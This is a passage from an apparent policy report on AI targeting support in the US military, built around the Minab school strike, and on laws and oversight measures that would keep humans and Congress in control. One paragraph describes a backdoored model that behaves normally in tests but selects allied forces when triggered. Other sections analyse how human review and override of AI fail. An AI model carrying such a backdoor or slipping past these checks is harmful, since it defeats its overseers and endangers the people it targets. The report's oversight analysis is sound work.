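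In November, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie announced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth and cited Minab as one reason. He argued that the confusion of battle could not excuse a mistake on the first day of a war, because the military had had months to choose its targets, according to an Associated Press story relayed by the Iranian agency Mehr (*نماینده همحزب ترامپ*). The inquiry could show whether planners used those months. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena the report, though the executive could resist.

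### The records needed to reconstruct one recommendation

Even the full inquiry might leave AI's role unclear. A reviewer would need six kinds of record to reconstruct one recommendation. The Berliner Zeitung says people documented every step in the Minab case, but it does not list what the files contain.

| Record | Why a reviewer needs it | What is publicly known in the Minab case |
|---|---|---|
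| Version of the model and software | To test the same system again | Nothing |
| Inputs | To separate bad data from bad analysis | Investigators found the outdated entry and the analyst's note of 2019 |
| Prompts or search settings | To see whether the question steered the answer | Nothing; no one has shown that a language model handled this site |
| Options shown and omitted | To see what the commander could have chosen instead | The site was a recommended target; its rank and the alternatives are not public |
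| Human changes and approvals | To see who checked, corrected or overrode the output | People recorded each step, but the department has not released the records |
| Time taken | To judge whether the review was a real one | Preparing target lists took minutes instead of hours; no figure for this target |

A signature is not enough evidence that an officer properly reviewed a target, because it does not show how long the review took. If one commander had to approve 1,000 targets in five 12-hour days, each would get an average of 3.6 minutes. The real figure may be much higher, because several officers could share the work and difficult targets would get more attention than easy ones. To know how much time a particular target received, a court or legislator would need a record of it.

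The model version may be the easiest record to lose, because the department wants to replace its models quickly and has been removing Claude. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports that Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, and that investigators examined whether any AI model was to blame for the error. For a committee to repeat such a test next year, the department would need to have kept the model, its settings and the data, as well as a record of the answer.

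### The inspector general and the September hearing

In May 2026 the department's inspector general reported that the institutions meant to prevent and study civilian deaths were largely "inactive", according to Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). Staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a platform to manage data on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee no longer met. Federal law still requires the department to run a centre for civilian protection.

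Ten Democratic lawmakers, led by Elizabeth Warren, sent Hegseth 20 questions and requested answers by 9 July. Among other things, they asked why the department had not cooperated with the inspector general. That failure matters beyond this review because an inspector general is one of the few people outside the chain of command who can examine both secret military decisions and the AI systems that inform them.

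Bloomberg reported that the cuts eliminated about 90% of the staff on civilian-protection teams across the department and reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one. No one on that team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake. But specialists who map the civilian surroundings of a target would have had a reason to look for a school.

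The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that holds hearings but does not handle bills, discussed military AI on 16 September. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, doubted that someone supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told members that a small change in input can greatly alter a statistical system's output, and that a complex system may make it hard to reconstruct a recommendation afterwards. He wanted policymakers to ask whether anyone could audit a system's decisions.

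Other witnesses spoke about the lack of data. The department must report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but it does not have to say whether AI contributed to them. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that information. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, asked how far, if at all, the department was checking the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such checks, nobody can say whether targets AI helped select are wrong more or less often than others. Feldstein also warned against blaming AI for everything, since it can detect changes in imagery and help verify intelligence. The analyst's note on Minab had gone without that kind of check since 2019.

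Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than the government. For instance, Newswav reported that an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian killed in strikes acknowledged to be AI-assisted.

In *Questions for Congress*, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) direct legislators to ask how the department uses AI for targeting and what protections against civilian harm it has in place. Minab is a good reason to ask about both together. A committee that asked only about the software might be told, correctly, that it had worked as designed, while one that asked only about civilian protection might never learn that staff expected Maven to provide part of it. The case also raises the questions of who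 was responsible for telling staff what Maven did not check and which office now compares its recommendations with the results.

### Would complete logs be enough?

Baggiarini (2024), a researcher at the Australian National University, thinks the common demand for more transparency in opaque AI is misguided for decisions to go to war. She argues that algorithmic systems let people see more while concealing more, through practices she calls invisibility, anonymity and fragmentation. In her view, AI-enabled decisions are therefore likely to undermine democratic legitimacy even if experts can inspect the algorithm.

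Her argument is theoretical, but Minab illustrates her point about fragmentation. One person wrote a database entry, another noted a change elsewhere, a third trusted the software and a fourth approved the target. A complete log could record all four acts without identifying anyone who had considered the whole decision, so voters might know everything that happened and still not know whom to hold responsible.

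The best counterargument is that human advice is often harder to examine. If a president decides something after a private talk with an old friend, the only record may be their own self-serving memories. Software can save the question, the answer and the time of each. Investigators can also run it again with one fact changed. For example, they could correct the classification of the Minab site and see whether Maven still recommended it. They can't retest a human adviser this way, because the adviser already knows how the conversation ended.

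This reply is convincing about evidence, provided the department keeps the records and a reviewer can get them. It is weaker on legitimacy, because even a perfect log is no use to Congress if only the executive can read it. Baggiarini may also be blaming algorithms for a problem that large organisations have always had. Armies divided responsibility among many people long before they had software, and legislatures dealt with this by making a minister or commander answer for the whole. Legislatures can still do that if they know that something went wrong.

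Targeting decisions are also easier to review than advice on whether to start a war, because a strike leaves a crater, witnesses and a file. The advice may leave only a summary that someone read aloud in a meeting. Of the six records, the options that never reached the president would probably be the hardest to recover.

### Do institutions matter more than the technology?

The United States and Israel have both used AI to find targets. American officials stress procedure and human approval, while disputed reports about Israel's use of AI in Gaza allege hurried checks and a high tolerance for error. If both accounts are accurate, similar technology has produced different results under different rules, and wartime pressures and military culture matter more than the software.

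The comparison is unfair, however, because the American picture comes largely from official statements and the Israeli one from journalists' sources. Bloomberg's sources on Minab describe an American operation with the same faults that critics find in Gaza: pressure for speed, too much trust in a system and too little checking. People followed the formal procedures that were in place.

Changes within the United States may be more informative. After a misidentification led to a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Biden administration built up its civilian-protection staff. Hegseth then cut most of that staff while Maven spread through the armed forces. Minab followed both changes, so it cannot show which did more harm. A better test would compare commands that use the same software but have different numbers of people checking for civilians. This would require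 reliable data on civilian harm from each command, but the department has stopped funding the platform meant to manage such data.

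## Laws that reserve decisions for humans

Most American rules on military AI require a person to exercise judgement before a machine uses lethal force, and several bills from 2026 would write that principle into law. But people approved the Minab target at every stage, so a rule that required only their approval would not have protected the school. A rule's effect depends largely on which systems it covers and what the person must do before approving.

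### The Pentagon's own standard

The Department of Defense's main rule is Directive 3000.09, a policy on autonomy in weapon systems last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An officer might meet the standard by approving each shot, or by deciding where and for how long a system may fire by itself. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before the military develops and fields them.

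The directive classifies weapons by what they do once someone has switched them on. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, although it may find and rank candidates first. Software that only gives advice fits neither category. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive therefore does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action for commanders.

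The directive applies to a drone that finds a missile launcher and fires on it by itself, because the drone is an autonomous weapon. If Maven finds the launcher and an officer then orders the strike, the directive may cover the missile used but does not cover Maven. Policymakers have paid less attention to software like Maven because they presume that it leaves human judgement intact. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this presumption flawed because the software shapes the choice before the officer sees it.

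They want the department to extend the directive to advisory systems, with these requirements:

- One person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force.
- Operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage.
- The department keeps logs and a readable record of the model's reasoning.
- Lawyers review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

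Human review would do little against some of the faults that worry Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Someone might tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but selects allied forces as targets when a particular trigger appears. An officer looking at a plausible target list would have no reason to suspect this, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways also recommend more testing and better security.

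The proposed requirements mostly concern targets and lethal force. An assessment of Iran's intentions that an aide reads to the president does not specify a target, so even the extended directive would probably not cover it.

The directive is also only department policy, so Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could apparently waive it, though no source cited here reports that it has. The board could not waive the requirement if it were set by statute.

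### Human control of nuclear launch

The policy for nuclear weapons is stricter. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" at every step critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on their use, according to the policy text that techyes reproduces. *Can Congress Bar Fully Autonomous Nuclear Command and Control?* (Deeks and Waxman, 2023) quotes similar language from a declaration that the US government proposed in February 2023.

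Because of the word "informing," this policy also covers the warnings and analysis that reach a president before a decision, which Directive 3000.09 does not cover. It does not specify how much the human must do, so an analyst who forwards a model's conclusion without reading it is arguably in the loop.

Congress also declared, in a statement of policy in the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and three colleagues had proposed an outright ban on using federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control. The ban would have covered choosing targets for a launch and applied even after an enemy had struck first.

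The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 NDAA would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, introduced on 2 June 2026, would also ban AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

A future president could rewrite the 2022 policy but would be bound by the committee's ban. However, the ban covers less than the policy. It would not apply to a system that wrongly reports incoming missiles, because such a system informs the president's decision without making it.

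### Three bills compared

Three other bills deal more broadly with lethal force. All came after the department's dispute with Anthropic, which Developments Today's *New Legislation Targets Autonomous Weapons* presents as the background to the push for legislation. congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) summarises a bill by Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin. Another Democratic senator, Adam Schiff, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act). In the House, Democrat Don Beyer introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* with Republican Tom Barrett and two other Democrats.

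| | AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) | HALO Act (S. 4697) | Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act (H.R. 9729) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Nuclear launch, autonomous lethal force, and domestic monitoring or targeting | Use of weapon systems in which AI recommends or attacks targets, or recommends courses of action | Intentionally lethal use of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons |
| Who must approve | The defence secretary, who must personally sign a waiver for autonomous lethal force | A "designated commander", the highest-ranking officer with command of the system | A human, through "oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" |
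| Records and checks | A written waiver, and an unclassified notice with a classified annex | Targeting data, decision logic and human actions | For five years, a check of AI-generated targets against a non-AI source |
| Exceptions | The waiver; domestic uses with an individual legal basis | No advance review for certain defensive, non-lethal and semi-autonomous systems | Missile defence |
| Status | Introduced 17 March 2026 | Introduced 8 June 2026; sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee | Introduced 16 July 2026; sent to the House Armed Services Committee |

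None of the three has become law, and each will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

The HALO Act comes closest to regulating advice, since it mentions AI that recommends "courses of action". The named commander would be accountable for an engagement regardless of how much the AI contributed to it. The required records would also give an investigator much of the information missing in the Minab case, although the bill's list of required records does not mention the options a system left out.

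But the HALO Act applies to AI in a weapon system, which it defines by what the system can attack. A department lawyer could argue that Maven attacks nothing and that only the missile at the end of the process is a weapon. The bill also exempts semi-autonomous systems from advance review if they cannot operate autonomously. So even if Maven counted as a weapon system, the military could put it into service without that review, though the rules on commanders and records would still apply.

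Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to jointly approve other systems before formal development and jointly review them again before the military could field them. A material change to a system's algorithms would require new reviews. That requirement would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's aim of giving commanders the newest models within 30 days of release.

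The HALO Act also holds these systems to the department's AI ethics principles and responsible-AI plan as they stood on 1 January 2025, before the Trump administration took office. The department therefore could not weaken the standard by rewriting those documents.

Its exceptions for automated self-defence are fairly narrow. A system under human supervision could skip the advance review if its job is to intercept sudden or massed attacks on a staffed base, or on a ship or vehicle with people aboard. That exception would not apply if the area the system defends includes a densely populated place or essential civilian infrastructure. A system would also need a commander's independent review before it used force against unauthorised targets or materially expanded its area of operations. This review would help in Deeks's example, where a cyber defence might wreck a power station.

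The House bill is less strict about what the human must do. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes its requirement for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means that oversight alone could be enough. Someone who watches ten drones and can call them back is overseeing them, even without approving any particular shot.

Its most original provision is the check against a non-AI source. This helps only if the source does not share the system's mistakes. At Minab, a commander who checked Maven's target against the outdated database would have found no discrepancy, but recent satellite images might have shown the school. The provision might not have applied anyway, since planners, not the AI, put the site into Maven. Minab seems to have involved both "bad data" and "rubber-stamp approvals," the two causes of failure that Sofia Guerra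 of Win Without War, an advocacy group that supports the bill, warned about in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026).

Slotkin's bill does most to ensure that a senior official takes responsibility, because the secretary could not delegate the waiver to a subordinate who was less likely to face questions from a committee. congress.wiki warns that the bill's comparison with human performance might let risky systems through if the human baseline is poorly defined, and that its classified annex could keep the important details from the public.

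### The 2027 defence policy bill

Congress rarely passes bills like these on their own, so sponsors try to add them to the NDAA. The fiscal year 2026 NDAA already required the department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and a standard way to assess the models it uses, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

The Senate committee's draft for 2027 goes much further. It largely follows a bill that two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June, and it borrows from another, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly had introduced four days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text into its own draft. Arms Control Association describes the main requirements:

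- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
- Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control.
- The system must keep records of its target selection data and logic.
- The department must follow the review process in Directive 3000.09, which would become law, and meet new criteria for testing.
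- The department must keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports. Anthropic had insisted on a similar limit on mass surveillance of Americans.

The draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, and largely accepts autonomous weapons. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds a list of features that a system must have. Those features can show that an operator was able to intervene, but not that the operator thought about the target. Enforcement may also be weak, because the draft relies on the department's operational testing office, whose budget the administration proposes to cut by two thirds.

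As reported, the draft's limit on lethal force applies when someone uses AI "to apply lethal force". Analysis for a cabinet meeting does not apply lethal force, so advice on whether to begin a war seems to fall outside the draft, as it falls outside the directive.

The House version requires the department to update its policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. If that were the only provision to survive negotiations, the executive would write most of the rules itself.

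The House passed its bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Eight days earlier, the Senate had voted 50 to 46 to open debate on its own version, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats blocked the Senate bill over total defence spending and the war with Iran, and did not object to the AI provisions themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that committee staff have since been negotiating a compromise.

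No compromise text had emerged by early December. In mid-November, the law firm Holland & Knight still thought an NDAA would probably pass, according to its analysis in The Legal 500. But Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, was unsure whether Trump would sign a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January, both bills expire and work starts again under Democratic leadership. Reed, who co-wrote the AI provisions, is in line to chair the Senate committee, so those provisions might well return.

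### Can Congress restrict the commander in chief?

Even if a bill passes, a president may refuse to follow parts of it on constitutional grounds. Deeks and Waxman examined the constitutional arguments likely to arise over Markey's nuclear proposal and expected similar disputes over other military uses of AI.

Defenders of the president would say that Congress can decide whether the military has a weapon but cannot tell the commander in chief how to use it in battle. The Supreme Court once wrote that the president may employ the forces at his command "in the manner he may deem most effectual". Supporters of a ban would reply that a ban sets general policy for a kind of machine and leaves tactics in any particular battle to the president. They would add that if Congress may refuse to fund a weapon, it may also fund the weapon with limits on its use.

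Both sides can cite precedents. Deeks and Waxman found only one law in which Congress had restricted the use of a weapon the military already had, and Congress repealed that law, which concerned anti-personnel mines, before it had changed anything. But in 1946 Congress gave custody of nuclear weapons to a civilian commission, although the president could order the commission to transfer them to the military. Deeks and Waxman think presidents often overstate their exclusive power over tactics, but they accept that nobody knows exactly where Congress's power ends.

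In 1996 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that it was "for the President alone" to choose the people who exercise operational command. Executive lawyers might also argue that this lets the president choose a machine. Supporters of a ban could answer that it protects the president's command by stopping software from making a decision that belongs to him.

The Office of Legal Counsel conceded in 1981 that Congress may forbid a president to delegate a duty that a statute gives him. But a president who relies on his own constitutional power to respond to an attack has a stronger case for delegating that response in advance, even to a machine.

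These arguments also bear on the 2026 bills, although Deeks and Waxman wrote before any of them existed. Slotkin's waiver looks relatively safe as a rule on delegation, because the secretary's power to grant it would come from the statute. The HALO Act is more open to challenge because it selects the accountable commander by rank and gives that officer "ultimate discretion" over the use of force. Executive lawyers could argue that Congress is choosing the president's commanders for him.

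Congress would have a stronger legal position if it banned spending on developing a system than if it only restricted the system's use. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and provide a navy, and therefore to decide what weapons they have. Suppose Congress allowed an autonomous launch system but forbade the president to switch it on. A president facing an attack could claim that the law stopped him from saving the country. If Congress had instead banned spending on building the system, he would have nothing to switch on, and would have to argue that the Constitution entitles him to a weapon Congress never funded.

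A development ban also avoids a practical problem. Even if a president could constitutionally override a ban on use in a few extreme emergencies, engineers might be unable to build a system that acts on its own only in those emergencies.

Withholding money works better for a launch system than for advisory software. Congress can refuse to buy a machine that only launches missiles. But a language model that the department buys to summarise diplomatic cables can also compare reasons for attacking Iran. Congress could still refuse to fund a product that advises on war, but an aide with access to the general model would not need that product. For software the military already has, Congress may only be able to restrict its use, which is legally weaker than refusing to fund it.

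The courts may never settle these questions. Deeks and Waxman thought a president might sign such a restriction into law while stating that he would apply it only where it was consistent with his powers as commander in chief. If he also announced that he had no plans to use such a system, neither he nor Congress would have much reason to press the dispute until a crisis.

### International rules

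The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover a planning system that a European army uses only for war, however much the system influences a minister.

The UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI in the military domain and on its risks in nuclear command. They reflect what most governments want but do not bind states. The American political declaration of 2023 is not legally binding either, and none of these texts gives a legislature a vote. In February of that year, Washington proposed that states keep humans involved in "informing" nuclear decisions, but the revised version that other states endorsed in November left that passage out.

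### Whose role does human approval protect?

These rules all require approval from someone in the executive. Directive 3000.09 requires it from a commander or operator, the HALO Act from a senior officer, and Slotkin's bill from the defence secretary. Decisions on nuclear weapons remain with the president. A president could therefore comply with all these rules while fighting a war that Congress had refused to authorise.

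A human approval rule ensures that at least one person must agree to a strike, but it does not require the president to get Congress's consent. The Iran war comes close to demonstrating this. Admiral Cooper said humans were always in the loop, but even if that was true of every strike, it had no effect on the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock.

Supporters of these rules mostly want to keep humans in control of weapons, rather than limit a government's power to start wars. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urges Congress to ensure that members of the armed forces have final authority over lethal autonomous weapons. The group could cite Vice President Vance, who had called for life-and-death decisions to stay in human hands. An administration can agree with that and remain just as free to start a war.

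Human approval can still help a legislature indirectly. It keeps in place some officers who might object, and a committee could subpoena the records that several of the proposals require. A ban on letting machines widen an attack would also reduce the risk that legislators first hear of a war after software has started it. These benefits depend on officers examining what they approve and on the executive handing over the records.

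A ban on building a system protects Congress more directly, because a president who wants the system must persuade Congress to change the law. Among the proposals here, the Senate's nuclear provision comes closest to such a ban. Under it, a president would need Congress's agreement before he could lawfully let AI decide on a launch, but he could still order one himself.

Many Democrats want the NDAA to end hostilities with Iran, but neither chamber's version would. If the Senate's AI provisions became law as they stand, commanders would have to exercise human judgement when using AI to strike Iran, but the president could keep ordering those strikes without a vote in Congress.

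## How legislatures can keep their say

To protect Congress's power as well as the judgement of the officer using the AI system, a rule has to make the president need something Congress controls, such as money or a vote. If it can't do that, it can at least ensure that legislators learn of a decision while they can still affect it. Once troops are abroad, legislators find it hard to vote to bring them home, because voters may see that as unpatriotic or weak. *Cyber Autonomy and Democratic Accountability* (Deeks, 2020) compares this to a one-way ratchet. Rules that apply before a government uses an AI system therefore give a legislature more leverage than rules that apply afterwards.

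### Treating high-risk AI like covert action

In a covert action, a government tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role. US law requires the president to find that the operation is necessary for identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The president must share the finding with congressional leaders and the intelligence committees, generally before the operation begins. Congress passed this law after several attempts and scandals, including the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

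Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes a similar law for high-risk AI. Before approving such a tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" that does five things:

- describes the tool briefly
- finds that its use is necessary to promote national security
- names the agencies that may use it
- assesses that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law
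- concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks

The president would notify certain committees soon after signing and keep them "fully and currently informed", including about serious failures and major changes in how agencies use the tool. Deeks also suggests banning uses of high-risk AI that are likely to influence American politics or public opinion, such as an agency using faked footage to win a debate about a war.

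A president who had signed a determination could not easily deny later that he had known about the system. Officials would also have a reason to debate the tool before he signed, as they do with covert action, where several administrations have had lawyers from different agencies review draft findings. But Congress would have no chance to refuse, because it would hear of the determination only after the president had signed it. He would therefore need the consent of no more people than before.

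The proposal may also fail to cover systems that only give advice. Most of Deeks's examples are systems that act by themselves, such as one that could start an armed conflict. Her general test is wider, covering tools that pose a significant risk of loss of life or that would seriously damage relations with other countries if their existence leaked. A system used to predict attacks for a president arguably meets this test, but a government lawyer could reply that the risk comes from the president's order, not the software. Congress could avoid this argument by explicitly covering any AI decision-support system whose output reaches the president in a discussion of whether to use force.

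Patel raises the harder problem that a covert action is a distinct event, whereas a command system may run all day and produce thousands of results. A single determination could cover all of them, and Congress would then learn that the system exists but little about what it recommends. Congress would have to decide which uses require a new notice. It could reasonably require one whenever an output enters a briefing that recommends force.

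The covert-action law has been in force for decades, but its AI counterpart is only a proposal. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Deeks still favours such procedural checks, partly because people agree on procedures more easily than on what the government may do. In Just Security, she recommends that if Congress can't agree on those checks, it at least require reports on how the executive uses AI in national security.

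### Approving automated self-defence in advance

Missile defences must act too quickly for legislators to vote on each use, but legislators can vote on the rules in advance. Congress has done something similar for cyber operations. The 2019 NDAA lets the president and the defence secretary order "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" only after they determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting a systematic and continuing campaign of cyber attacks on the United States. The defence department must report each operation to the defence committees within 48 hours.

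Deeks's article on cyber autonomy explains how this permission is also a limit. Officials must know who is attacking, so the law would not support a system that hits back at every intruder. It might support one that responds only to attack signatures from the four named states. The limit could fail if another country disguised its attack as Iranian to provoke a fight, or if a president claimed that the Constitution lets him respond to a fifth state anyway.

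Deeks recommends that legislatures that accept autonomous cyber tools specify where the military may use them, against whom and with what effects. They could require "hard stops on escalation", such as a rule that the system must get a person's approval before it attacks a target it has found. They could also require that the effects be reversible, so that a system may shut down an attacker's server but not destroy it. Congress could set similar limits on missile defence, such as a ban on firing at the launch site, and have its permission expire after a year.

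Narrow wording matters because a legislature can lose control by consenting in advance. According to *Delegating War Powers* (2024), every major American war of the previous sixty years relied on authority Congress had given the president in an authorisation. For example, presidents have interpreted the 2001 authorisation, which has no end date, very broadly.

Presidents may have their own reasons to accept a narrow authorisation. *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict* predicts that presidents facing a major power will stretch their claims of self-defence, but argues that these claims have limited use, which makes cooperation with Congress, including prior authorisation, more attractive. Prior authorisation would also put an officer who has to switch on an automated defence on firmer legal ground.

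### Conditions on money

Legislatures have long attached conditions to funds, with mixed results. In 1984 Congress tried to end the Reagan administration's funding of the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. Officials found other money, partly from secret arms sales to Iran, in what became known as the Iran-Contra affair. Legislators may also vote for money they would rather refuse. A federal appeals court recognised in 1973 that a member of Congress could oppose the Vietnam War and still vote to fund it to avoid abandoning the troops already fighting.

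Congress could attach funding conditions to AI advice software or to the actions it recommends. It could refuse to fund a warning system unless the department preserves the system's records, or refuse to release emergency money until someone outside the department has confirmed the threat. The Global Security Contingency Fund is a partial precedent for the second condition. When Congress created the fund in the 2012 NDAA, it required the secretaries of state and defence to decide on spending jointly and report to several committees.

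The wording of a condition determines how easily an executive can get around it. If a legislature bans paying for "offensive" operations, the executive can argue that an operation isn't offensive. It has much less room to argue about a ban on spending more than a stated sum after a stated date.

### Experts and a second set of facts

Most proposals for handling a crisis rely on people inside the executive. In the policy report by Erskine, Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, argues for "experts-in-the-loop", senior officers and intelligence specialists who know the subject, make the decision and have enough technical training to understand the software's output. She contrasts them with technicians, who may know how a model works but not why a rival is moving its missiles. Davis would prohibit automated decisions on the resort to force altogether. In the same report, Yee-Kuang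 Heng of the University of Tokyo recommends a "challenge function", which would assign some people to question AI-assisted analysis. He wants governments to build this habit in normal times, since staff are unlikely to learn it during a crisis.

Some writers doubt that people can correct a system this way. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* calls real-time override "structurally fragile", because operators have the same information as the machine and process much less of it. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) put more of the blame on the surrounding organisation. In their view, a person who formally approves each target has little control if speed, the number of targets and the incentives leave no time for review.

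Both criticisms are more convincing for targeting than for a decision on whether to go to war. Governments make few decisions about war, and a diplomat who met the rival's generals last week may know something that no sensor recorded. But the experts work for the president, so their doubts help Congress only if a rule requires written dissents to go to its committees along with the official finding.

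Requiring independent confirmation of the facts would go further. A president can now declare an emergency on one agency's warning or on none. Congress could require a second agency, using its own sensors and another supplier's model, to state in writing whether it agrees before most of the money becomes available. This proposal is an inference from the joint fund and the arithmetic of false alarms, and no one has tried it for an emergency finding.

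### Four requirements for the software

System design can provide some protection. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, a response to the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, Wei and Shu (2026) define "decision sovereignty" as a state's ability to keep authority over a decision even when a company supplies the model that informs it. They argue that having a person somewhere in the process does not guarantee this, and set out four requirements.

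| Requirement | What it means for a warning of attack | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staff can contest a recommendation | An analyst can reject the warning without bringing the planning system to a halt | People often reject machine advice in experiments, but none of those experiments tested this design |
| Staff can trace it | The analyst can see the model, its version, the sources of the data and the rules behind the warning | Partly tested: explanations made Israeli personnel weigh advice on targets more thoughtfully |
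| The system sends serious or unclear cases upward | A warning that could lead to war goes automatically to senior reviewers | Proposed only |
| A recommendation cannot execute itself | The system cannot move forces, fire or release money | In use, since a person orders each strike in Maven, but not tested as a protection against a hasty war |

Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual and did not test any of their four requirements. Their design keeps control with the state rather than its supplier, but in practice "the state" would mean the executive. A president could have a system that met all four requirements and still show Congress none of its output.

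A legislature could adapt the design so that when the system sends a case to senior reviewers, it also notifies a committee's secure office. That office could also receive the records that Wei and Shu want, including the prompts, the model version and every human intervention. Wei and Shu also want the military to be able to replace one company's model with another's. Investigators could examine an old recommendation after such a change only if its records were kept.

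### Records, expiry dates and the burden of the vote

The Minab case showed which records an investigator needs. A law would also have to specify who holds them. If the department has the only copy, it can delay access until its own inquiry ends. Congress could require the department to deposit a sealed copy with the Government Accountability Office, the auditor that works for Congress, on the day of the decision. Deeks suggests in the report by Erskine that defence ministries commit to open reviews of AI errors, modelled on reviews of civilian casualties, but the recent cuts to American civilian-protection teams suggest that a voluntary commitment may not last.

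Expiry dates change who has to win a vote, regardless of what investigators find. Because of the veto, a president can now keep an emergency or a war going with the support of 34 senators. If the power instead ended on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it, the president would need majorities in both the House and the Senate, so the outcome could be reversed even if no legislator changed their mind.

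France uses a version of this rule. Its government must inform parliament within three days of intervening abroad, and parliament may debate the operation but not vote on it. If the operation lasts more than four months, the government must ask for approval to continue. Germany normally requires a vote beforehand, and in an emergency its government must seek approval much sooner than France's. The French rule makes it easier for a government to act quickly when it has to, but four months is long enough to finish many campaigns, and by then soldiers may already be in danger.

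The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution is meant to work the same way, but officials can reinterpret the word "hostilities" more easily than an expiry date for money. If a law lets them spend from an emergency account until 30 June, they know when to stop without having to decide what counts as hostilities.

Deadlines can also be too short. Legislators who had to renew the same power every ten days would soon do so without reading the evidence. A first vote after ten days and a second after three months might hold their attention better, though nobody has tested which interval works best.

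### What a legislature needs of its own

These measures work only if legislators can understand the material they receive. In 2004 the defence committee of Hungary's parliament had a budget of €4,000. Congress has far larger committees, but Deeks still describes its staffing as thin. Even the executive can misunderstand its own systems. In 2013 the American director of national intelligence admitted that agencies had unintentionally misdescribed a telephone surveillance programme to the court supervising it. He said the technology was complex and the National Security Agency had lacked a shared understanding of it.

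Legislatures therefore first need technical staff with security clearances. Deeks proposes a joint committee on AI with permanent staff who would stay on after elections. Short courses can teach other staff the basics, and Stanford University already runs one on AI and cyber security for congressional aides. A legislature that doubts its own expertise could appoint a commission of independent specialists with security clearances. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board offer partial models. Patel notes that the American board would need a much wider mission and more resources to cover military AI.

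Staff also need access to the systems and the contracts. Congress waited months to see a classified presidential policy on who may approve offensive cyber operations, and an AI model may be harder to inspect than a written document. Even the Defense Department may lack access to a model's training data if the contract leaves it with the supplier. Deeks recommends that defence ministries write contracts that let them see the data, the training process and the known limits of what they buy. Congress could require the same rights for its own auditors. It could also ask to watch the military test a system and to see the lists of high-impact AI systems that an October 2024 presidential memorandum told agencies to compile each year.

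Finally, legislatures need tools that the executive does not control. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress scientific advice until it closed, and some experts want to revive it. A modern version could run a copy of a warning model in a secure room, change one input and see whether the warning disappeared. It could also buy commercial satellite images, like the one that showed the school in Minab, to check some official claims without anyone's permission. It would still depend on the executive for intercepted messages and agents' reports.

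### A warning at two in the morning

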